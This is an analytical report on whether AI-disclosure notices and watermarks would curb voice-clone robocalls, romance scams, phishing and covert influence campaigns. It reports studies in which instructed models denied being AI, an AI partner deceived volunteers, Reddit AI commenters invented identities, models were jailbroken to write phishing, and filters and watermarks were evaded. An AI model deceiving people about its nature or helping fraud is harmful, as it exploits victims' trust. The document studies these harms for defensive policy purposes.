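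Cloned voices can also play a smaller part in a fraud. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) covers an FBI warning about scams before the 2026 midterm elections. Besides cloning candidates' voices, the scammers used fake political action committees, investment pools and voter registration pages. A person who types their details into a fake registration page gives them to the scammers even if they never hear a cloned voice.

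### Compulsory AI notices on phone calls

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent to call and during each AI-generated call. The agency reasoned that such calls carry a higher risk of fraud, The Verge reported. The FCC was still developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and by late 2025 it had shown signs of moving towards looser regulation, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

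Kramer's criminal trial is a good argument for a compulsory notice. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the suppression law didn't apply, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and it was only a straw poll (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers added that the recording never named Biden, who wasn't a declared candidate. Under a notice rule, a prosecutor could have avoided these disputes by showing only that the voice was AI and that the recording didn't disclose it.

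One objection is that offenders will leave the notice out, and Kramer's conduct supports it. He had already displayed a false number, called people without their consent, and failed to name the sender, so he probably wouldn't have obeyed another disclosure rule. He testified that he meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI, and a spoken notice would have spoiled the demonstration.

Penalties have had little visible effect on Kramer either. The FCC calculated its $6 million fine by charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. He has refused to pay. In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and barred him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. He told a reporter he wouldn't pay that either.

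The companies that carried the calls have been easier to hold to account. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number, but an industry group traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life as its customer, and from there they were traced to Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. By 6 February the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic. In August Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half what the FCC had first proposed. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo must also check each customer's identity against independent records, and may use level A only for numbers that it supplied itself.

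Voice Broadcasting was the best place to stop the calls. Kramer emailed it the recording on Saturday, a day before the dialling began, so any watermark would probably still have been intact. The voice-security firm Pindrop later identified ElevenLabs' software as the source, so detection was also technically possible. But an alert that merely flagged the recording as AI-generated would have helped only if it led someone to ask whether Biden had agreed to it. Anyone who played the recording already had reason enough to ask, because they could hear a president's voice telling his own supporters not to vote.

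The main US restriction on AI voices in calls requires callers to get consent, not to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the robocalls, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers therefore need prior consent for most AI-voiced calls to mobile phones, even if the message is honest.

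In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive that requirement for political calls. It said the change would help campaigns reach more voters, and in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The proposal would limit callers to three calls in 30 days. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objected that this limit would do little because so many campaigns and committees could each make their own calls. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

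The consent rule won't stop a determined forger, but it keeps lawful recorded political calls uncommon. Mobile phone users who never agreed to such calls have a reason to distrust one, whether the voice is cloned, imitated by a person or the candidate's own. If campaigns could send AI calls without consent, voters would lose that reason for distrust, and an AI label would not replace it.

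## Scams by text: romance-baiting and phishing

The Arup fraudsters and Steve Kramer imitated people their targets could recognise, but scammers who work by text often don't need to. In a *romance-baiting* scam, a scammer with an invented identity befriends the victim online, often as a romantic partner, and steers them into a fake investment. The victim can't check the story by calling the real person, because no such person exists. In *phishing*, the scammer sends a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or another trusted sender, to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. AI now helps to write the messages in both scams, but both worked without it, and only a fully automated romance scam depends much on hiding that AI was used.

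### From a wrong number to a fake investment

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of romance-baiting. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside the industry, mainly in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

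In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers, for example by pretending to have texted the wrong number. In one case that OpenAI reported, the scammers commented on their targets' social media posts, most often about golf. Workers quickly find out each target's job, family situation and investing experience, and drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. They move the rest to an encrypted app, where the platform on which they met can't monitor the conversation.

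The Line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day, shares an invented life story and occasionally mentions successful investments. One survivor played a woman in her thirties and gave her a job in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for many details about it.

In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and direct the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The platform shows early profits, and the victim can often withdraw some real money. The scammers then press for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw those, the scammers invent fees, frozen accounts and system errors.

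In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff handled the scripted conversations of the Hook and Line stages. The other 13 per cent handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues treat the work of the 87 per cent as work that AI could take over. The figure comes from a single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders reported a similar hand-over from junior to senior staff.

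Romance-baiting work is already close to mechanical. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker who said of the scam operation, "Everyone is a robot there." He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models.

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT every day. Workers had it polish rough drafts, translate messages, and draft replies from the chat history. C4ADS (2026), a security nonprofit, examined two sets of tools from the compounds and found that one offered four translation services powered by language models, covering over 100 languages. But a 2025 report by the research company Graphika found little use of generative AI in romance scams, though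 the company has since seen more. The insiders' accounts are probably more reliable about text, since an outsider can't easily tell that ChatGPT polished a fluent message.

None of the insiders described a Line stage run entirely by AI. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to a model. That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) ran AI romance scams in a simulated online environment and estimated that medium-sized open models could cut the cost by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough, and the safety features of the leading companies' models were effective.

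### A week with a human partner and an AI partner

To test whether AI could handle the Line stage alone, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and didn't reveal that one partner was an AI.

The human partners came from the lead author's university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The AI partner used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Other software split the AI's replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, kept the AI offline at night and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners followed seven-day plans based on scam playbooks. On the fourth day, for example, the AI pretended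 to have a fever. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46 per cent installed the AI's app and 18 per cent installed the human's. Participants also gave the AI a higher overall trust score (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both partners equally). They typically sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

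The 46 per cent who complied with the AI were ten people and the 18 per cent who complied with the human were four, a difference of six. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers, gives a p-value of about 0.03. If one of the four refused the AI, the p-value rises to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

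The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had been mentioning since the fifth day, and some participants may have found the productivity app more useful. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing the app was a much smaller risk than sending savings to a stranger. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. The human partners were also amateurs, while real scammers have months of practice and bosses who may beat them if they fail.

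The study is good evidence that an AI with the right instructions can pass as human for a week among people who aren't looking for an AI, and it suggests that the AI can win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person. It can't show that AI would be two and a half times as effective as a professional scammer.

A larger experiment is consistent with this finding on trust. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. When the questions were personal and the students believed the partner was human, those who read AI-written answers felt closer to the partner than those who read a real person's answers (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The AI disclosed more about its invented self,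 which seems to explain much of the difference. Small talk produced no clear difference.

### Asking the partner whether it is an AI

A suspicious victim can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but the reply can strengthen the deception. One participant in the seven-day study asked because the partner's answers were so nice and caring. The AI replied that it was typing in between work projects, and the participant ended up "really convinced" that the partner was a software developer working from home.

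After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, saying that people had noticed oddities during the week and explained them away. This result supports part of the concealment hypothesis, since learning that an AI was present changed how people read the same conversation.

The researchers had told the AI to deny being an AI. In a separate test, they gave similar instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model five questions, 20 times each. The questions ranged from "Are you a bot?" to a plea that deceiving people with AI is unethical. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. Their developers say the models should be honest about this, but a single sentence in the instructions was enough to override that training.

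These models are now old, and *Cheap Date?* suggests that newer ones from the leading companies are harder to use for romance scams. But a company that trains its model never to deny being an AI cannot control an open model running on a scammer's computer.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether content filters would detect the scam. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they generated 250 week-long dialogues covering the Hook and Line stages and had experts check a sample. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8 per cent of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2 per cent and Google's Perspective API flagged 1.6 per cent. In every case, the filter had mistakenly flagged an innocent message. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. By contrast, Llama Guard flagged 97.6 per cent of a comparison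 set of tax scams, which use urgent, threatening language.

This was a hard test for the filters, because the dialogues stopped before the scammer asked for money, and two of the three tools look for abusive language, not fraud. But an AI company would face the same difficulty. The scammer's purpose is almost completely hidden at this stage, because the company sees only friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues propose software that follows whole conversations and looks for fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn to money. However, if a human takes over for the Sinker stage, the AI company can't see the turn to money. Outside information can help. OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported scams after journalists shared their findings, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

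### Whether victims would leave an AI partner

Even a perfect AI notice would achieve little against the scams that insiders described. The victim is talking to a trafficked worker, and would learn from the notice only that AI had translated or polished the messages. One of Koorimannil's targets was a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, who would probably not have been surprised that a woman in Singapore used a translator.

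A scam with a fully automated partner is different because it depends at least partly, in principle, on hiding AI. The scammer promises a future together, which makes no sense if no person is behind the messages, and many victims would probably leave if they learned this.

Experiments suggest that a label alone has a smaller effect than one might expect. Kleinert and colleagues told some students that their conversation partner was an AI. Afterwards, those students reported less closeness than students who thought they were talking to a person (3.72 against 4.17, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Their closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation, nearly as much as in the other group. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed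 using AI, and attributes this to lower perceived legitimacy.

None of this research covers a person who learns about the AI after a month of daily messages. The students knew from the start, so they had no reason to feel betrayed. A scam victim would also learn that the partner had lied about everything, so a late notice should have a stronger effect than the experiments suggest. But the victim would be attached by then. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes Jean Booth, whose doubts had not ended her relationship with a boyfriend called Donnie, although they had never met or spoken by phone. She waited for him to fly in, though part of her knew he wouldn't come. Hours later he wrote that he couldn't get a ticket and asked for money again.

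Some people choose an AI partner. One interviewee in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) trusted theirs "even more than I trust my best friend". A scammer could therefore offer an openly artificial companion that eventually recommends an investment, and a notice disclosing that it is AI would not stop the scam.

Warning people about the partner's aim may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI with a hidden incentive, and some saw warnings about its manipulative tactics. The warnings reduced how far the AI shifted their beliefs and lowered trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations. The drop in trust can't be compared directly with the effect on closeness among the German students, but it came from revealing the AI's purpose to people who were talking to an AI either way.

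Scammers could also replace hidden AI with the human workers they started with. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, describes trafficked staff who spend 16-hour days texting. If every automated chat partner had to disclose that it was AI, the syndicates could keep using people, but they would lose the saving from automation, which *Cheap Date?* estimates at over 90 per cent. They would probably contact fewer victims, but they would also have more reason to keep trafficking workers.

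Fake dating apps, where every profile may be artificial, depend the most on hiding AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions that the company disrupted a network of such apps. More than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Someone who joins to meet people has little reason to stay once they know the profiles are AI. But the scammers can hide this because they own the app and decide what it displays, just as the FaceStealer hackers controlled their fake version of Zoom.

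Human staff can also do some of this work. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reported on paid dating sites whose marketing partners employ "chat operators" to build up models' profiles and translate their love notes. The sites deny paying models to pose as genuine dates.

### The fake platform takes the money

In romance-baiting, the conversation prepares the victim for the theft, which happens when they deposit money on a platform that the criminals control. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200, with versions for laptops, tablets and phones.

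Victims who learn only that the partner is an AI may still trust an account that shows large profits and has already paid out once. They will probably keep their savings if they learn that the platform is fake, even if they still trust the partner. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) cites a warning from the FBI's San Antonio office that victims end up on professional-looking websites run by criminals.

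An AI notice may also be missing when the victim decides whether to pay. Insiders consistently said that senior people handle this stage, the Sinker, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. A human may therefore be writing the messages, and a provenance signal may have nothing to mark. An earlier notice could still help by ending the relationship before the senior person takes over. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange, by contrast, can question a transfer to a known fraudulent platform without knowing who or what wrote the messages.

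One victim had refused to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing discomfort, then asked for help managing his own account and let the victim decide how much to put in. A warning about this tactic would have been more useful than a notice about who wrote the messages.

### Phishing and the false sender

A phishing email deceives people about who sent it, usually without claiming that a person wrote it. This deception was already effective before language models. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier research, describes a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. Overall, 13.3 per cent clicked the link, but 37.3 per cent did when the email threatened their course registration.

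AI makes it easy to write a plausible pretext for each recipient. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied AI-written emails that drew on people's public social media posts. One group of participants rated these emails, and another rated phishing samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The first group rated its emails as more realistic and less suspicious than the second group rated the samples. Both groups knew a moderate amount about phishing, so the result doesn't depend on unusually naive readers.

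However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship. The AI emails used details about a particular person, which mass phishing usually lacks, and a patient human could have written something similar. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those with better personalisation or a more credible sender tended to arouse less suspicion (rank correlations of −0.49 and −0.44). The study also measured ratings, and people may respond differently to an email in a full inbox than to one they are rating for researchers.

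*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) measured whether 108 older volunteers would click links in AI-written phishing emails. Each volunteer received one to three emails, with a link that led to an explanation of the study. Some recipients clicked, including on an email that Meta AI had written even though the request openly stated a malicious purpose. The test shows that AI-written phishing can work on real people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show which kind works better.

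Phishing mostly does not depend, in principle, on hiding that AI was used. If a fake message from a bank carried a true notice saying "AI helped write this", few recipients would find it odd, because they expect banks to automate their mail. A notice that revealed the true sender would stop far more phishing. Mail servers can already check whether a message came from the internet domain it names, but a scammer can pass that check by registering a similar-looking domain.

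### Why an AI mark means less as honest use grows

An AI mark could still help a spam filter if malicious emails carried it much more often than honest ones. How much it helps depends on how many honest people use AI. An invented example illustrates this, under the optimistic assumption that every AI-written email carries a readable mark, even though watermarks are weak in short messages.

Suppose that all AI-written emails carry a mark, that 1 per cent of emails are malicious, and that AI wrote 80 per cent of the malicious ones. In 10,000 emails, 100 are malicious and 80 of those are marked. If AI also wrote 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest emails, another 495 are marked. Of the 575 marked emails, 80 are malicious, or about 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all emails.

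The table shows what happens as honest use grows while the scammers change nothing.

| Honest email written by AI | Marked honest emails | Marked malicious emails | Chance that a marked email is malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 495 | 80 | 13.9% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 7,920 | 80 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 9,405 | 80 | 0.8% |

At 50 per cent, the mark provides very little information. At 80 per cent, it provides none, because honest and malicious emails carry it equally often. Above 80 per cent, a marked email is slightly less likely to be malicious than an average one.

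The mark's value as evidence is the ratio between the two rates of AI use, which is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 in the first row and 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 in the second. A filter multiplies the odds of malice by this ratio. Suppose other signs, such as an unfamiliar sender and an urgent link, already put the chance of malice at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the mark is independent of those signs, a ratio of 16 raises the chance to 80 per cent, while a ratio of 1.6 raises it only to about 29 per cent.

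In the earlier video-call example, the deepfake detector's errors caused the false alarms. A more accurate detector wouldn't help here, because every mark is already correct. Even in the most favourable row, a filter that blocked all marked email would stop 495 honest messages along with 80 malicious ones.

Scammers can also switch to models that add no mark. If half of the AI-written malicious emails came from such models, only 40 would be marked. If 50 per cent of honest emails were written with AI, a marked email would then have a 0.8 per cent chance of being malicious, below the 1 per cent for email in general. Honest writers have no reason to avoid tools that add a mark, so most marked emails will come from them.

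## Covert influence campaigns and fake accounts

A propagandist needs many people to hear a story, preferably from sources that seem independent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The definition doesn't mention AI, and in the campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026, hiding the AI mattered much less than hiding the sponsor. Hiding the AI matters more for networks of AI-run accounts that pose as ordinary people, because they would lose much of their influence if readers knew that AI ran them.

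### A Russian front with real researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran the Social Research Center, a platform that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the operators used an invented person called Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre. Much of this material appeared to be original research by the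 employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The operators hid the sponsor from both readers and staff. They used little AI, so even a notice on everything made with AI would have left much of the centre's output unmarked. Even if ChatGPT had written every message from Mia Clark, a notice saying so would probably not have made an employee resign, since many real managers use AI for their email. The researchers needed to know that Clark didn't exist. When companies hired North Korean IT workers, by contrast, the employer was the one who didn't know whom it was dealing with.

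Another Russian group, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute listed as affiliates at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. The group used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but a reader could have exposed the institute by emailing one of the listed experts.

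### Forged instructions and faked leaks

The Russian campaign in Latin America seems to have spread furthest through a forged instruction to schools. The operators said in internal reports that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a fake address, posing as the regional education directorate. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news outlet's report that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

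The operators hid who had sent the emails and why. As with phishing, disclosing that AI had helped write them would have changed little, but a phone call to the directorate would have exposed the forgery.

Hiding the use of AI mattered more in the faked leaks. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected some of the claims. A leaked document is interesting only if someone inside the organisation wrote it, so a reader who knew that ChatGPT had written all of it would probably dismiss it. These forgeries therefore depended in principle on hiding AI. But a person who knows what an official letter looks like can forge one in an afternoon without AI, and a notice disclosing AI use would not apply to it.

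Forgery was a small part of what the operators did with ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Most of the AI text was therefore for the operators' own bosses, who may not have minded how their staff wrote it.

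The operators also had to deceive OpenAI, which doesn't allow access from Russia. They hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), but they couldn't hide their requests to the model from OpenAI. It caught them by investigating accounts, without readers having to recognise AI text. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped to get them caught.

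### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used seven false identities to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles in English and write pitch emails to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial company's campaign for a client, but couldn't identify the company.

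The operators hid from editors that the journalists were invented, who was behind them, and how much AI had contributed. Disclosing the AI use would have led some editors to reject the articles, especially at publications that ban AI-written work. Others might have accepted the AI use, because many people who write in a second language use AI to correct their English. Learning that the journalist didn't exist would have given an editor a much better reason to refuse. Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the invented writers' author pages after the operation was exposed. But the site learned all three facts at once, so its response doesn't show which mattered most.

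Linvill said that AI helped the operators produce text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian campaign would have struggled more a few years ago. So the operators may have needed AI without having much need to hide it, like the North Korean workers who used Claude to do their programming.

An editor could have asked each new writer for a video call and references from previous editors, though this would have taken a small outlet some time. These checks would not have covered every place the articles appeared, because one of the personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

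The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. They hid the use of AI, the sponsor and the coordination behind the comments, but the comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rates campaigns on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads into public discussion. It put the Iranian comments in Category 2, the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Russian campaign in Category 5, the highest rating it has given to a campaign it disrupted. It based the Russian rating on the politician's public response to the Bandera story. OpenAI confirmed that the press had published matching stories, but it warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

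One remark by a politician can raise a campaign's rating even if the public takes no notice, so a high rating does not mean that anyone changed their mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

The ratings do fit a wider pattern among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got material into real news media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more content and better translations but did not solve the problem of getting that content to people in a credible way. A newspaper gives a story an audience and credibility that a new account with no followers cannot.

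However, OpenAI sees only campaigns that use its own models, and it may miss the most careful of those. Most of its record also predates AI that can run accounts unsupervised, which could make fake accounts more convincing.

### The AI commenters on r/changemyview

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests that AI accounts can persuade people who are willing to argue. The researchers tested AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds, so counting deltas gives a measure of persuasion.

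From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used their accounts to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum. They randomly assigned each discussion to one of three methods. In the generic version, the AI received only the original post. In the "community-aligned" version, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In the personalised version, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the AI used these guesses in its reply. A researcher checked each comment before posting it.

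The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The comparison group included everyone who commented, however hastily, so this doesn't mean that the AI beat the forum's best debaters by that margin. Awarding a delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of changed belief, and it doesn't show what the person thinks a month later.

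The most important gap in the experiment, for the concealment hypothesis, is that the researchers never posted comments with an AI label. It therefore can't show how much worse the same arguments would have done if readers had known that AI wrote them, and other experiments have found that labelled AI messages can still persuade. But some comments also relied on invented experiences, with the AI posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. An AI notice would have destroyed the authority those experiences gave the comments. Leaving it out also broke the forum's rules, which already barred undisclosed AI comments.

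After the researchers contacted them, the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that people came to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to take part in research. They pointed to a less intrusive design by OpenAI, which took existing discussions from the forum and asked paid evaluators to compare AI replies with human ones, without posting anything.

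The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know about a technique that malicious groups could already use. The first point has some merit, because people may behave differently when they know they are judging AI. But it is a better reason for hiding the AI during the test than for inventing a rape survivor, since the researchers could have tested anonymous arguments instead. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

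They had also misled one of the models by stating in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. This was purpose concealment, and telling the forum's users that AI was involved would not have revealed it.

### Many accounts with one operator

A campaign could run thousands of such accounts at once. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a "swarm" as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each agent can write in its own style and adjust to the replies it gets. Older bots were easy to find because they repeated the same text, but a swarm's accounts can look like separate people who happen to agree.

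Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms will create a false consensus. People tend to adopt opinions that seem common in their group, and they reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence. But that agreement is only useful evidence if the strangers are independent. If each independent supporter of a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.2, twenty supporters multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If one operator controls all twenty accounts, they should together count as no more than one person and multiply the odds by at most 1.2. The accounts can therefore mislead people even if every post is true and none is persuasive on its own.

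Early, crude versions of such campaigns already exist. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents that opened their own fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. US officials said the agents handled every stage, including coordinating messages.

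Automated swarms are probably the strongest case for the concealment hypothesis among harms that require large numbers. A perfect notice would tell readers that the apparent crowd contained no people, and most would stop counting it as public opinion. The operator would have no cheap substitute, because replacing thousands of automated accounts means hiring staff to run them, whereas the FaceStealer hackers could replace a deepfake with stolen footage. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run fake accounts before the 2016 US election, so a government can afford some of this, but not a lasting personality and tailored replies for every account. Platforms can also use the signal to remove the accounts before readers see them.

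The main objection is that readers need to know about the shared operator more than about the AI. If twenty people each used an AI assistant to write an honest post, their agreement would still be genuine. As with email, an AI label becomes less informative as honest use grows, so a swarm could hide among the labelled posts. A notice that one operator ran twenty accounts would expose the false consensus whether the operator used AI or paid staff.

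Platforms can look for signs of this coordination, such as shared devices, linked logins or accounts that always support one another. Operators leave these traces because they need tools to manage so many accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who posed as Chinese immigrants and US residents online and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. A well-designed swarm would leave fewer traces, so it would help to have evidence from the text itself as well.

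### Detecting a watermark across hundreds of posts

A watermark that is too weak to detect in one post can become obvious in several hundred. The simplest way to see why is the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which works differently from the one Anthropic uses for Claude. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured list and the rest. The software then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely. Someone with the key can recreate the lists, count how many words in a text come from them, and compute a score:

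z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- **T** is the number of words checked. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
- **G** is the number of those words that are on the favoured list.
- **γ** (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, so γT is the number of favoured words that unmarked text would contain on average.
- **z** is how far G exceeds that average, measured in standard deviations, the usual size of chance variation.

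If γ = 0.5 and the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60 per cent, a 40-word post would have 24 favoured words, where chance would give 20. The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, so the score is 4 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.3. Around 13 per cent of unmarked posts of that length would have at least 24 favoured words, so this score is not enough to accuse anyone. A forged 300-word document with the same share of favoured words would score about 3.5, and unmarked text would score that high only a few times in ten thousand.

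A platform might pool 500 such posts from accounts it suspects of working together. Of their 20,000 words, 12,000 would be on the list instead of the expected 10,000. The standard deviation grows only to about 71, so the score would be about 28, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If only a tenth of the posts carried the mark, the surplus would fall from 2,000 words to 200 and the score would fall to 2.8.

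| Posts pooled | Share of posts with the mark | z |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 100% | 28.3 |
| 500 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 28.3 |

The score is proportional to the marked share and to the square root of the number of posts. If the marked share falls to a tenth, an investigator needs a hundred times as many posts to get the same score.

The calculation assumes that the investigator has the right key. If the operator used models from four companies, the investigator needs four detectors, because each one misses text from the other three companies' models. The calculation also assumes that nobody has translated or reworded the posts, and that the model has enough choice of words in casual posts to reach 60 per cent.

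Repeated slogans, which are common in campaigns, can also cause false alarms because the formula treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. With a given key, the same pair of words always gives the same result, so 500 copies of a phrase provide no more evidence than one, and the detector has to count repeated phrases once. To avoid another source of false alarms, the investigator must choose the group of accounts for some other reason before checking the score. An innocent group has about a two in a thousand chance of reaching a score of 2.8, so someone who tests 1,000 such groups should expect about two false alarms.

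Even a score of 28 would show only that the group used a particular AI heavily, and a translation club might score as high. If there were also signs that one operator controlled the accounts, the score would be useful evidence that the operator had automated them.

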